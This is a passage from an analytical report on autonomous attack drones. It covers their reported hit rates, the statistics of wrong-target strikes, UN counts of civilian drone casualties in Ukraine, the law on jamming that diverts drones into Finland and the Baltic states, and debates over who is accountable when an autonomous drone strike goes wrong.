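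CSIS, drawing partly on interviews with drone makers, found that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. The Decoder gives the underlying success rates as 10 to 20 per cent without it and 70 to 80 per cent with it. If those rates are right, the improvement could be anywhere from three and a half to eight times, so the CSIS figure is cautious. A crew that loses most of its drones to jamming has much more to gain from autonomous navigation than a crew with fibre-optic drones.

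Crews often can't tell whether a strike succeeded. Dmytro Vovchuk of NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian maker of target-lock software, said in 2024 that heavy electronic warfare around valuable targets sometimes prevented visual confirmation, according to The Christian Science Monitor. If a company excludes unconfirmed strikes from its statistics, it omits many attacks made in the conditions its software was designed for. If it counts them all as misses, it may understate how well the software works.

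Even a perfectly measured hit rate does not show whether the crew chose the right object. Suppose a crew launches 100 drones and mistakenly marks a civilian car for two of them, but makes no other errors. If 20 per cent of the drones hit what the crew marked, it can expect about 20 hits on military targets and 0.4 on civilian cars. At 80 per cent, it can expect about 78 and 1.6. The crew then needs only a quarter as many drones to destroy the same number of military targets. Because both kinds of hit rise fourfold, the number of civilian cars hit for each military target destroyed stays the same. The higher hit rate means fewer drones come down in the wrong place, but it does not improve identification.

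### Trials of two German drones

In autumn 2025 the Virtus, an attack drone made by the German company Stark, failed in all four of its strike attempts before British and German evaluators. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Financial Times and Handelsblatt, reports that two of the failures happened in Germany, where a drone veered off course, its battery caught fire and the wreckage fell into woodland. Days later the Virtus missed twice at a British Army base in Kenya, and one drone caught fire on impact after a battery malfunction. Stark responded that its philosophy relied on "disciplined experimentation and rapid iteration", according to Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*.

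The reported results were much better by December. DroneXL (2026) reports that General Carsten Breuer, the head of Germany's armed forces, cited hit probabilities above 90 per cent for both the Virtus and its competitor, Helsing's HX-2, after trials at a German army training centre. If the Virtus had had a 90 per cent chance of hitting in the autumn, the chance of four failures in a row would have been one in 10,000. So either Stark greatly improved the drone within weeks or the December trials were easier, and the hit rate alone is not enough to tell which.

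These failures appear to have been problems with flying and batteries. Jalopnik's *Peter Thiel-Funded War Drone Demonstration Goes Up In Flames (Literally)* reports that Stark designed the Virtus to look for targets by itself when jammed, but nothing in the accounts suggests that it attacked something it had mistaken for its target. A drone can hit a wrong target on a military range only if the organisers have put something there that it should leave alone.

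Published hit rates for the HX-2 range from about a third of attempts to almost all of them. The lowest comes from German press reports, which Militarnyi's *WELT* summarises along with Helsing's reply. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* repeats a much higher rate given by soldiers in a Ukrainian state media video, which is a weak source for a claim of success.

| Hit rate given for the HX-2 | Setting | Who supplied the figure |
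|---|---|---|
| About 35 per cent | Combat in Ukraine | German press reports |
| About 80 per cent | Combat in Ukraine | Soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade |
| Above 90 per cent | German army trials, December 2025 | Germany's most senior general |
| Close to 100 per cent | Trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya | Helsing |

The lowest figure probably refers to the same flights as a Politico report, cited by The Jerusalem Post, that Helsing's drones hit five times out of 14 in the Donbas region. Fourteen attempts are too few to estimate the hit rate precisely. If the flights were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 13 to 65 per cent. Helsing disputed this account and pointed out that the unit that tested the drone at the front then requested more than 1,000 others. The request is reasonable evidence that the soldiers found the drone useful, but they could have found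 it useful even if it missed half the time.

It is hard to reconstruct a hit rate for the Kenyan trial from press accounts. Jalopnik, relaying the Financial Times, reports that Helsing hit five targets in the British trial in Kenya and 17 in the German one. *The British Army tests the Helsing HX-2 in Kenya* (Molinelli, 2025) reports 15 uses of the drone there, all but the first by Scottish infantry. Five hits in 15 strike attempts would be a rate of one third, far from Helsing's figure. Perhaps some of the 15 flights were not strike attempts, or the count of five covers only part of the exercise. One strength of the trial is that ordinary soldiers flew most of the missions, since a manufacturer's own pilots would probably have done better.

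### The share of attacks that are wrong

For a drone that searches for its own target, the danger depends on what is in the area as well as on the software. Let p be the share of the objects it meets that are lawful targets, s the chance that it attacks a lawful target it meets, and f the chance that it attacks something else it meets. Then:

**Share of attacks that are wrong = (1 − p)f / (ps + (1 − p)f)**

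The fraction is the rate of attacks on things that are not lawful targets divided by the rate of all attacks.

Suppose that s is 0.9 and f is 0.02, so the drone attacks 90 per cent of lawful targets and 2 per cent of everything else. These values are invented, but software that achieved them would be quite good for many purposes. If half the objects on a stretch of front are lawful targets, then for every 1,000 objects, drones would on average attack 450 of the 500 lawful targets and 10 of the 500 other objects. About 2 per cent of the attacks would therefore be wrong.

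Suppose the army sends the same drones along a road behind the front, where only one object in twenty is a lawful target. Of 1,000 objects, 50 are targets and 950 are not. The drones attack 45 of the targets and 19 of the other objects, so about 30 per cent of the attacks are wrong. In a town with one lawful target among every 200 objects, about four in five attacks would be wrong.

An overall accuracy figure can hide this. On the road, the software decides correctly on 976 of the 1,000 objects, so its seller could honestly advertise 97.6 per cent accuracy. At the front, where its attacks are far less likely to be wrong, its accuracy would be only 94 per cent. To cut the share of attacks on the road that are wrong to 2 per cent, the developers would have to reduce f to about one in a thousand, a twentyfold improvement.

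A person who reviews the drone's choices can greatly reduce wrong attacks if there is a link and enough time. A reviewer who approves all the lawful targets on the road and rejects four out of five of the others would cut the share of wrong attacks from 30 per cent to about 8. Automation bias would make the reviewer less effective. The formula also applies to an operator who finds targets without software, using the operator's own values of s and f.

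Limits on area and time, like those in the ICRC's proposed treaty, protect people partly by raising p. The limits need to be tight because targets move. If every tank has left the search area before the drone arrives, p is zero and any attack the drone makes is wrong. With f at 0.02, a drone that examines 100 other objects has about an 87 per cent chance of attacking one of them, if its mistakes are independent. A drone that stops searching early is then much safer than one that searches until it finds something to attack.

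The calculation gives its worst result when software cannot tell two groups apart. Defense & Aerospace Technology Report's *The Drone Revolution* (2026), a blog article that draws on reporting by IEEE Spectrum, states that AI cannot reliably distinguish Russian soldiers from Ukrainian ones, or combatants from civilians. If a drone treats all soldiers alike, f equals s and the formula reduces to 1 − p. When one in ten soldiers in the search area is friendly, about one attack in ten will target friendly troops. Improving the drone's ability to recognise people in general would then produce more attacks without making any of them safer, and only the boundary of the search area would protect friendly troops.

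In real software, the value of f depends on what else is in the area. The software is more likely to confuse an army truck with a removal lorry than with a cow, and removal lorries are common in some places and absent from others. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) make a related point about military AI in general in *Stop Saying "AI"*, that whether a use is permissible usually depends more on its context than on the system itself. An error rate measured in one place therefore needs to be tested again before a commander relies on it somewhere else.

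### What a clean test record can establish

A company may report that its drone made no wrong strikes in testing. If the true chance of a wrong strike is r, the chance of completing n independent trials without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. Unless n is small, this falls below 5 per cent once r exceeds about 3/n. A clean record therefore supports, at most, the claim that the error rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence.

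Thirty trials without an error would still be consistent with an error rate of up to 10 per cent. Showing that f is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 such trials with objects that the drone should not attack. Seventeen hits on a range that contains only old tanks provide no evidence about whether the drone would attack a bus.

The trials also have to be independent, which is harder than it sounds. A hundred passes over the same parked tank on one sunny afternoon are closer to one trial than to a hundred, because fixed software will give much the same answer to much the same picture. Its makers learn more from ten varied scenes than from repeating an easy one.

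The TFL-1 module's first ten test launches all hit their designated targets, but only about half of its first 20 combat launches did, according to RBC-Ukraine, which was relaying an article in Le Monde. These failures were misses rather than strikes on the wrong target, but the same statistical reasoning applies to both. Ten hits out of ten would support only the claim that the module misses less than about 30 per cent of the time. If its true miss rate on the test range had been 50 per cent, the chance of ten hits in a row would have been about one in a thousand. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, and conditions at the front were almost certainly harder.

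Opponents create some of those conditions deliberately to make the software fail. Marc Lange, a German defence analyst quoted in the blog article, says that flat images fool recognition systems too easily, and that Russia has painted birds on the backs of its drones to confuse such systems. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, thinks drones need sensors that cover several parts of the spectrum to tell a decoy from a real target. Attacking an inflatable tank in an empty field only wastes a drone. A decoy in a village is more dangerous because the attacker may accept some risk to civilians for a military gain that does not exist.

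Bad weather and unfamiliar ground can weaken target recognition even when nobody is trying to deceive the software. Kate Bondar of CSIS expects "pretty good full autonomy" in aircraft within two or three years, "at least in good weather". CSIS also finds that recognition models need constant new data from the battlefield to stay accurate. Trial results therefore go out of date whether or not developers retrain the software, because battlefield conditions change and retraining changes the software itself.

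Outside assessments agree that vehicles are easier to recognise than people. RBC-Ukraine reports that recognising people on foot remains difficult, and the blog article describes software as good at following tanks and Shaheds but poor at tracking infantry on motorcycles and buggies. These assessments are useful for deciding what to test, but they do not include counts of false identifications, so nobody can use them in the formula.

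### The record of human operators in Ukraine

The record of human operators is a standard for judging the machines, and UN monitors have documented much of that record in Ukraine. *Deadly Drones* (2025), a bulletin by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, attributes at least 395 civilian deaths and 2,635 injuries to short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. Russian attacks on territory controlled by the Ukrainian government caused 89 per cent of these casualties. The monitors verified the cases through site visits, interviews and other evidence, and examined more than 100 videos from Russian drones over the Kherson region. They had no equivalent Ukrainian footage because Ukraine had not published any.

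The toll has since grown quickly. Short-range drones killed 111 civilians and wounded 710 in July 2026, the highest monthly figure of the war, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026). Those casualties equal more than a quarter of the total for the first three years. EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026) reports 562 casualties for September, and the October figures total 448. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine suggests that a temporary local ceasefire may partly explain why overall casualties in the Kherson region fell in October. A monthly count can therefore fall without operators becoming more careful.

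Some of the strikes may have been honest mistakes. *Deadly Drones* reports that soldiers on both sides have used vehicles that look civilian, which makes civilian drivers harder to recognise. About two-thirds of the drone casualties were men, compared with 50 to 55 per cent for other weapons in the Kherson region, and the monitors suggest that operators may have assumed that men were soldiers. This is plausible, but men may also do more of the driving and outdoor work near the front, which would expose them more to a weapon that follows moving targets.

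Other strikes are very hard to explain as mistakes. Drones attacked ambulances and emergency workers on at least 29 occasions, although Ukrainian ambulances carry distinctive emblems. In October 2024, a 68-year-old man in the Kherson region got out of his car when he noticed a drone following it. He pulled at his grey hair to show his age and raised his hands to show he was unarmed. The operator had a camera, a working link and time to stop, but dropped a munition on him. A UN commission has separately concluded that Russian drone units attacked civilians in three provinces, according to JURIST's *UN commission finds Russia targets Ukraine civilians using short-range drones*.

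Some operators may not have cared whether their target was civilian or military, which falls between a mistake and a deliberate attack on civilians. The footage shows drones scanning a wide area and then, in some cases, apparently attacking the first moving vehicle they found. An operator who attacks this way may hit a family car without having judged whether it was civilian or military. The bulletin does not divide its 3,030 casualties between mistakes, indifference and deliberate attacks, and doing so would depend heavily on knowing what the operators were thinking.

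An attacker's own records may be of little help in measuring how often its weapons hit the wrong target. A local official told the monitors that Russians had killed a 71-year-old man as he walked down a street and had then posted the video, describing him as a Ukrainian soldier. A unit could count that attack in its statistics as a successful strike on a lawful target.

No one can calculate an error rate from the UN figures, because the monitors do not know how many strikes there were. If Russia launched roughly 9,000 drones a day in October, in line with the count reported at the start of December, that month's 448 verified civilian casualties amount to about one for every 600 drones. This ratio is a poor measure of how well operators recognise civilians. Most of those drones probably flew at soldiers in places that few civilians enter, many never reached a target, and a single strike on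 a bus can injure dozens of people. The UN figures also cover both one-way attack drones and drones that drop a munition and fly home.

### Comparing people with software

None of these trials, sales claims or casualty records compares how often people and software attack the wrong target in the same conditions. Comparing the hit rates with the UN casualty figures would be particularly misleading, because the hit rates leave out mistaken choices of target and the casualty figures leave out most of the strikes that harmed no civilian. The Ukrainian officer's account of AI-assisted drones overlooking tanks that pilots could see doesn't show how often those drones attack the wrong target, since a cautious system can overlook many tanks and still be less likely than a person to attack a bus.

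The Australian experiment with trainee officers counted every case its participants judged, so it can provide an error rate. They were wrong in more than a fifth of cases, even on clear video. But that rate combines shooting someone harmless with failing to shoot a real threat, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult scenes. It would be unfair to compare this error rate with a drone's performance against parked vehicles in good light.

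Any estimate of the danger that human operators pose to civilians should include deliberate attacks, but these attacks are not evidence of how well people recognise what they see. A comparison that counted every civilian casualty against human operators, but assumed that commanders would always give the software lawful instructions, would make the software look much better than it is.

A fair test would show pilots and software the same recordings, including poor and interrupted video, with a realistic proportion of buses, ambulances, friendly vehicles and people trying to surrender. The organisers would also test pilots using the software, as many crews now do, and report each kind of error separately. Ukraine's collection of labelled battlefield footage could supply some of the recordings. The main problem would be that analysts presumably produced many of the labels by looking at the same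 video, so software that matched every label would repeat any mistakes they had made, such as taking a civilian for a soldier.

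## Who answers for what jamming does

Enemy jamming can throw a drone off course and make it hit the wrong target, even when its crew chose a lawful one and its software worked. In 2026 this became a regular problem in Finland and the Baltic states, which were not at war, as Ukrainian drones heading for Russian ports crashed there.

Military lawyers have traditionally asked much less of the people who switch on a jammer than of those who launch a drone, because radio noise usually breaks nothing by itself. That makes sense when a jammer interrupts a conversation between two enemy headquarters, but less sense when it disrupts a drone carrying a warhead over a town.

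### When jamming counts as an attack

Article 49 of the First Additional Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", whether offensive or defensive. Many of the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution apply only to operations that meet this definition, according to *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a reference page from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia. A commander whose jamming counts as an attack must therefore weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage and look for a less harmful way to get the same result.

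If the jamming is not an attack, the main remaining duty is the Article 57 duty to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. This duty covers every use of a jammer but includes no test for how much harm is too much.

Robert Lawless and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at West Point, set out the usual view in *Electronic Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2024). Jamming is generally not an attack, because its effects are temporary and it destroys nothing. An armed force may therefore sometimes jam civilian equipment that it could not lawfully bomb. But jamming becomes an unlawful attack if its purpose is to make aircraft collide, or to keep rescuers away from an earthquake so that more people die. Lawless and Nasu consider the law less clear when commanders can foresee such deaths but do not intend them.

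The word "attack" also causes confusion because American doctrine calls most jamming "electromagnetic attack", whatever harm it does. Governments disagree about the word's legal meaning too. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, examine how different national interpretations of "attack" affect cyber operations, which, like jamming, can cause harm without an explosion.

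Hospitals have separate protection, which applies whether or not the jamming is an attack. The ICRC reads the First Geneva Convention as forbidding the intentional disruption of a hospital's medical communications. Lawless and Nasu doubt that a jamming crew could always comply, because hospitals may not transmit on a special frequency and their signals look like other signals. Their doubt is reasonable when the crew cannot identify a transmitter, but planners with maps usually know where the hospitals are.

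### Diverting an armed drone

Maxime Nijs, a researcher at Ghent University, examines a harder case in *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026). In it, an attacker sends satellite-guided drones at a military headquarters. The defender jams satellite navigation over a wide area, and one drone veers into a block of flats and kills civilians.

Nijs concludes that the attacker did not break the rule of distinction, because it aimed at a military target and the legality of that decision depends on what the attacker expected beforehand. The defender's position is more disputed. Boothby, another legal writer, calls this kind of defence "parrying" and argues that it is not an attack, because the defender only turns the enemy's violence away from its target and does not choose where it lands. Nijs answers that an operation is an attack if physical harm is reasonably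 foreseeable, even if nobody controls where the harm occurs. The defender expects at least some of the drones to crash, which destroys them and may also hurt people below.

Nijs seems to have the better argument when the jammed weapon is armed and people live nearby, though Boothby's position has some intuitive appeal because the attacker built and sent the warhead. A gunner who shoots at the same drone is clearly using violence against it and must consider where it will fall. It would be odd if a jamming crew had fewer duties when its method is just as likely to bring a live warhead down on a street.

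Even if this jamming counts as an attack, it would rarely be unlawful. The defender is aiming at enemy drones, which are lawful targets, and saving a headquarters is a substantial military advantage. However, the defender would have to weigh the likely harm to civilians against that advantage. If the drones may have another means of navigation, the jamming is less likely to work and so justifies less civilian harm. In a crowded district, the defender would also have to consider guns or lasers if they are available and likely to hurt fewer people. Deliberately steering a drone into a civilian building by spoofing would plainly be unlawful.

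The attacker has duties too. An attacker who knows about the jamming should expect fewer drones to get through, which reduces the advantage that can justify civilian harm. Nijs also suggests that the duty of constant care may require drones that can withstand known kinds of interference, for example by having a second way to navigate. An attacker who could use such drones but does not might be making an indiscriminate attack.

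Under Nijs's approach, the attacker need not count the civilians whom the jamming itself endangers, because they are victims of the defender's attack. Boothby does not treat the jamming as a second attack, so on that view the attacker should arguably count them, since its own warhead does the damage. Either approach makes someone consider the people in the flats. But each side may adopt the theory that suits it, with the attacker blaming the jamming and the defender blaming the warhead, so that neither includes those people in its planning.

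### How the American directive treats jamming

The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons covers "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force", which appears to include jamming. But it excludes unarmed platforms, cyberspace capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system. It does not define "unarmed", and it refers readers to a separate military dictionary for the definition of "weapon system".

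A drone that carries a jammer and no warhead could therefore count as either armed or unarmed. If it counts as unarmed, the directive does not apply. If the jammer counts as a weapon, the drone's designers must allow appropriate levels of human judgement, and the drone must meet the directive's requirements for testing, training and legal review. It would still not normally need review by senior officials, because the directive exempts autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment.

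A drone that jams a radar and then dives into it is armed, so the directive applies. If an operator selected the radar, and the drone has no mode in which it selects targets itself, it is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. If the drone selects the radar, it needs that review. The jamming exemption does not apply, because the directive's flow chart limits it to weapons that *only* apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

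The exemption works well for a jammer that blocks a radar, but less well for one that disrupts armed drones over a town. Jamming a drone is non-kinetic force against equipment, but it may cause the drone's warhead to hit a home. A jammer meant only to stop drones would probably still qualify, because the exemption depends on how a weapon is "intended to be used". On Nijs's reading of the law of war, using the same jammer would count as an attack, because that test depends on foreseeable harm. An American jammer could therefore count as non-lethal when officials decide who reviews it and still be subject to the full law of targeting each time a crew uses it.

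The exclusion for cyberspace capabilities creates a similar difficulty. Software that breaks into a drone's controls and diverts it might count as a cyberspace capability, while a transmitter that diverts it with false satellite signals might count as a weapon, even though the danger to people under the flight path would be much the same.

Reviews under the directive also cover one weapon at a time. In a combined package, an autonomous jammer and a strike drone with target lock could both be exempt from senior review, even though the jammer might cut the link the operator uses to control the strike drone. Realistic testing could reveal the problem only if the testers fly the two together.

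### What an automated jammer decides

The simplest jammer transmits continuously on the frequencies its crew has set. A more automated one first detects signals, compares them with stored descriptions, and selects which to disrupt and when to start and stop. A network of jammers may also select which transmitter responds. This is a form of target selection, although the target is a signal and the software may have very little information about the machine or person using it.

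Approving each transmission would often be impractical, because a drone's signal may change faster than a person can react. The crew's main controls are the limits it sets beforehand and the off switch. These give it fairly good control over the transmission but much less over the consequences, because a crew may see a drone turn away from a port without knowing where it lands. A crew jamming satellite navigation may be unable to detect most of the receivers it affects, because they don't transmit.

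Ivo Müürsepp, a lecturer at Tallinn University of Technology, has described what appears to be a Russian network of many small jammers. Each covers a radius of about 25 kilometres, and some are reportedly on mobile phone towers, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia scrambled jets over a drone no official has identified*, a trade analysis that relies partly on Estonian public broadcasting. Public accounts do not show how much of this network is automated. If the jammers run whenever drones approach, the important human decisions are where to put them and when to turn the network on, and nobody makes a separate decision about each drone.

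The risk then builds up as more drones are diverted. Suppose, for illustration, that each diverted drone has a one in 1,000 chance of killing someone. A commander could reasonably accept that risk to protect a port from one drone. But after 500 diverted drones, the chance of at least one death is about 39 per cent, if the risks are independent. Proportionality is a judgement about a particular attack, so it may never require anyone to consider that total. The duty of constant care suits the problem better, because it continues for as long as the jammers operate and could require a commander to change the network after the first few crashes.

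Jamming therefore does not need a person's approval for every transmission the way a strike on a van in a town does. But a commander who jams armed drones near civilians should make much the same judgement about civilian harm as one who launches them, and make it again when drones start landing in the wrong places.

### Stray drones in Finland and the Baltic states

Most of the documented cases began with Ukrainian attacks on Russia's Baltic ports. Reuters' *Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026) reports that these ports handle nearly 40 per cent of Russia's oil and gas exports, and that Kyiv and the Baltic governments have usually confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and blamed Russian jamming or spoofing. The evidence for that explanation varies a good deal.

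| Date and place | What happened | What officials established or said |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, Tartu County, Estonia | A drone with explosives crashed in a field | Evidence pointed to Ukrainian origin; investigators could not establish whose actions brought it there |
| 23–25 March 2026, Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia | Drones crashed in all three countries; one hit a power station chimney | Drones came from Ukraine's attacks on Russian ports; Russian electronic warfare was the likely cause |
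| March and April 2026, Finland | Four drones with explosives came down | Jamming and wind diverted them; the prosecutor closed the case |
| 7 May 2026, Rēzekne, Latvia | Drones hit an empty fuel depot | Ukraine confirmed the drones were its own and blamed Russia |
| 19 May 2026, Estonia | A Romanian fighter shot down a drone | Probably Ukrainian, during heavy Russian jamming and spoofing |
| 11 November 2026, Baltic states | At least four drones strayed into their airspace | The drones crossed during Ukrainian strikes on Russia; no reports of injuries |
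| 27 November 2026, Latvia | A drone briefly crossed the border | Latvia had not identified its origin |

Finland has published the firmest conclusion about why stray drones went off course. Its police first investigated "grossly negligent endangerment" after Ukrainian drones entered Finnish airspace, according to DW, and Ukraine apologised. In September the border guard concluded that strong jamming in the eastern Gulf of Finland, together with the weather, had thrown the drones off course. The prosecutor found no grounds for criminal liability (Lehto, 2026, *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*). The Finns had the wreckage and had detected interference at the time, so this is good evidence that jamming was a cause. The quoted findings do not identify who was jamming.

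Estonia's first investigation shows how hard it is to assign responsibility. Two days after the August 2025 crash, the head of the country's security service blamed intentional Russian signal disruption, according to TVP World's *Wreck of Ukrainian combat drone found in Estonia*. After four months, investigators described the drone as Ukrainian in origin but could not establish its exact route or whose actions had brought it to Estonia. ComplexDiscovery reports that they needed legal assistance from Russia, but that such cooperation was not functioning. The investigation did not confirm the security chief's early statement, though it may well have been right.

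Officials disagree about whether Russia deliberately steers the drones into its neighbours. Lithuania's foreign minister, Kęstutis Budrys, said it does (Ukrinform's *Russia deliberately redirects Ukrainian drones toward Baltic states*). An Estonian defence ministry adviser said more cautiously that the drones "either strayed off course or were diverted" (RBC-Ukraine's *Estonia names those responsible for drone incident and refutes Russia's propaganda* (2026)). Kyiv Dialogue calls claims of systematic takeovers "likely exaggerated" and considers navigation errors more plausible in most cases.

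The cautious view fits the evidence better. Jamming and wind were enough to explain the Finnish crashes, and the targets were close to the border. The Estonian power station is less than 50 kilometres from the port of Ust-Luga, according to ERR News' *EDF commander*, so a small error is enough for a drone to reach it. None of this rules out deliberate redirection in a particular case.

Governments also have political reasons to emphasise one cause. Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński (2026) observe in *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* that Baltic authorities aim to stress Russia's responsibility and present Ukraine as acting in self-defence. According to the Atlantic Council's *How Russia exploits drone incursions in the Baltics*, Russia claims that the Baltic states let Ukraine use their airspace, and the Baltic states deny this.

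### Civil aviation

Jamming that protects a port from drones also reaches airliners. In spring 2026, Finland's communications regulator, Traficom, observed round-the-clock interference with aircraft satellite navigation in the south and centre of the country (*Interference affecting mobile communications and satellite navigation services continues in Finland*, 2026). As of May, public maps put the areas around Estonia, Finland and Kaliningrad in the worst category, meaning that more than 10 per cent of passing aircraft had detected interference in the previous day.

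That percentage measures the share of aircraft that encountered interference, not the share that were in danger. Modern airliners have other ways to navigate, and Lawless and Nasu discuss a force that jams a large area of international airspace expecting crews to use them. They think lawyers might disagree about whether this is acceptable. Such jamming is probably not an attack if the expectation is reasonable, but it leaves each crew with one fewer safeguard when something else fails. The duty of constant care would at least require the jamming force to consider that added risk.

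The rules on jamming are stricter in peacetime. Traficom's *Satellite navigation service interferences in Finland* states that national law and international spectrum regulation both prohibit intentional interference with radio communications, although it recognises "self-protection" jamming around critical infrastructure in conflict areas. Nijs leaves open whether international telecommunications law still applies between countries at war with each other. Finland and Russia are not at war, so Finland's complaint is simpler. Traficom has sent Russia new interference reports, but it cannot switch off a transmitter across the border.

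### The fuel depot at Rēzekne

On 7 May 2026, three Ukrainian drones crossed from Russia into Latvia, and two hit a fuel depot in Rēzekne, according to European Pravda's *How the Ukrainian drone incident brought down Latvia's government* (2026). C4ISRNET's *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (2026) mentions only two drones. The strike damaged four empty tanks about 40 kilometres inside the country and hurt nobody.

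The Ukrainian planners were aiming at Russian ports. If their intended target was lawful, hitting the depot did not break the rule of distinction. But drones had already crashed in Finland and all three Baltic states, so the planners had good reason to expect that jamming could send more across a border. The duty of constant care would plausibly require them to consider a route farther from Latvia, a second means of navigation, and a setting that ends the flight safely when the drone can no longer determine its position reliably. The public evidence does not show which of these they considered or could feasibly use. Later that month Estonia's defence minister told Ukraine to send its drones "as far from NATO territory as possible", according to Newswav's *Europe's risk from Ukrainian drones* (2026).

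A Russian crew that jammed the drones to protect a port would have been acting in defence, which is lawful in principle. In Nijs's view, the jamming would also have been an attack, so the commander had to weigh the danger to people in Latvia. The earlier crashes were a warning to the Russians too. The expected harm from diverting a few drones over thinly populated country might not have been excessive, but that does not excuse a commander who never considered it. If the crew instead spoofed the drones to make them hit Latvia, it was using Ukrainian warheads against a target it had chosen, and defending the port would not justify that.

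Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, blamed Russian electronic warfare for "deliberately diverting Ukrainian drones from their targets in Russia". C4ISRNET took this as the strongest public confirmation yet that Russia redirects drones towards its neighbours. Sybiha did not quite say that, because a crew can deliberately push a drone away from a port without choosing where it goes next. He also speaks for the government that launched the drones. The drones' navigation data, if any survived, might reveal a false position, but establishing what the Russian crew intended would probably take Russian records or a witness.

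Ukraine acknowledged the drones, apologised and offered Latvia help, which was a reasonable way to accept its part in the incident. The apology does not settle whether Ukraine or Russia owes compensation under the general rules of state responsibility. Calling the jamming an "attack" does not settle whether Latvia could respond with force, either. *"Attack" as a Term of Art in International Law* (2022) distinguishes the attacks that targeting law regulates from the "armed attack" that lets a state act in self-defence. A Russian jamming operation could be an attack on Ukraine's drones without being an armed attack on Latvia.

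The clearest consequences fell on people who had neither launched nor jammed a drone. Latvia's prime minister said Defence Minister Andris Sprūds had lost the public's trust, and Sprūds resigned three days after the strike. The governing coalition then collapsed, though European Pravda questions whether the drones were the real reason.

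## Who is accountable when a drone strike goes wrong

Latvia's defence minister lost his job three days after the strike on Rēzekne, although he had neither launched nor jammed a drone. Politicians can be held responsible for harm they did not directly cause, but a criminal court must link a particular person to the harm and establish what that person knew. Some philosophers and campaigners argue that no court could fairly do this once a drone selects its own target. Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala were among the states that raised this problem at the UN in May 2025, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

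### The responsibility-gap argument

The best-known version of the argument comes from the philosopher Sparrow (2007), who imagines in *Killer Robots* an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender. Its designers built it to make decisions they could not predict. Its commander sent it out but did not order the bombing, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine.

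1. People are to blame for a death only if they had enough control over what caused it and enough knowledge of what might happen.
2. When a weapon selects its own target, no designer, operator or commander has enough of either.
3. So nobody can fairly take the blame when the weapon kills someone it should not have.
4. It is wrong to fight with weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

Sparrow defends the last step by appealing to respect for the enemy. If nobody accepts responsibility for a decision to kill, the attacker treats the dead "like vermin", and their relatives never learn who decided or why. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but objects to weapons that usually kill without anyone being to blame, and thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

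Human Rights Watch set out the legal problem in 2015. A crime requires both a criminal act and a guilty state of mind. A machine could carry out the act, for example by striking a civilian, but it has no intentions, and its operator may have neither intended nor foreseen the strike. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) adds that modern AI makes the problem worse, because operators often cannot tell how the software reached its result and so cannot predict the next one.

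### Control and knowledge before launch

Sparrow's imagined bomber has reasons of its own and can revise its goals. In the same article, Sparrow accepts that weapons which only steer themselves or pursue a target raise no new ethical questions compared with other long-range weapons. A drone that attacks whatever its software classifies as a truck is much closer to those weapons than to the imagined bomber. It has no aims of its own that could displace the responsibility of the people who sent it, so for one-way attack drones the argument has to rest on unpredictability.

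Unpredictability is a matter of degree. A commander may not know which vehicle a drone will strike on a busy road, yet know from tests that a good share of its attacks there will hit the wrong one. In ordinary life, that knowledge is enough for blame. People are reckless when they knowingly take an unjustified risk, and negligent when they miss a risk that a careful person would have noticed. A driver who speeds past a school, for example, can be reckless without knowing which child will step into the road.

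Simpson and Müller (2016) make this reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, using the example of child soldiers, whom Sparrow places in the same grey area as nearly autonomous machines. A ten-year-old may not be fully responsible for a killing, but the adults who armed the child certainly are. Simpson and Müller compare arming the child to giving a learner the keys to a car and letting them drive off alone. The reply is persuasive whenever the people who deploy a drone know, or could easily find out, that it is not good enough for the task. It also answers the claim that nobody has control, because somebody chose the search area and decided what the drone would do without a link.

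Simpson and Müller's reply still leaves a gap in responsibility, but a smaller one. They describe a bridge that a flood destroys. If engineers built it to a reasonable standard and such a flood comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame for the deaths. They call the required reliability a "tolerance level". At least one of the user, the engineer and the regulator is responsible when a system fails in conditions it should have withstood, but possibly nobody is when the conditions were beyond those.

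Jamming is the main reason armies want drones to finish attacks by themselves, so it cannot be treated like a freak flood hitting a bridge. Any reasonable tolerance level for such a drone has to cover what it does when jammed. The bridge comparison is also weak because people who cross a bridge benefit from it, whereas an ambulance crew on the other side of the front gets nothing from the drone that endangers it. Simpson and Müller recognise that it matters who bears a risk, and think that some autonomous weapons could distribute risk fairly, but their argument depends on armies and regulators setting the standard honestly.

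They also point out that one bad result may not show whether a system met its standard. If a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, a single case doesn't show whether the drug exceeds that limit. Similarly, one ambulance strike could be a rare failure of good software or a typical failure of bad software. To tell which, investigators would need to know how the software had performed on other flights.

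### An ambulance struck after the link is lost

Suppose a commander sends a drone to look for army trucks on a road behind the front. An operator is supposed to approve each target, but the commander has chosen a setting that lets the drone keep searching and attack by itself if it loses contact. Jamming cuts the link, and eight minutes later the drone strikes an ambulance with a clear red cross on its roof, killing the driver and a patient.

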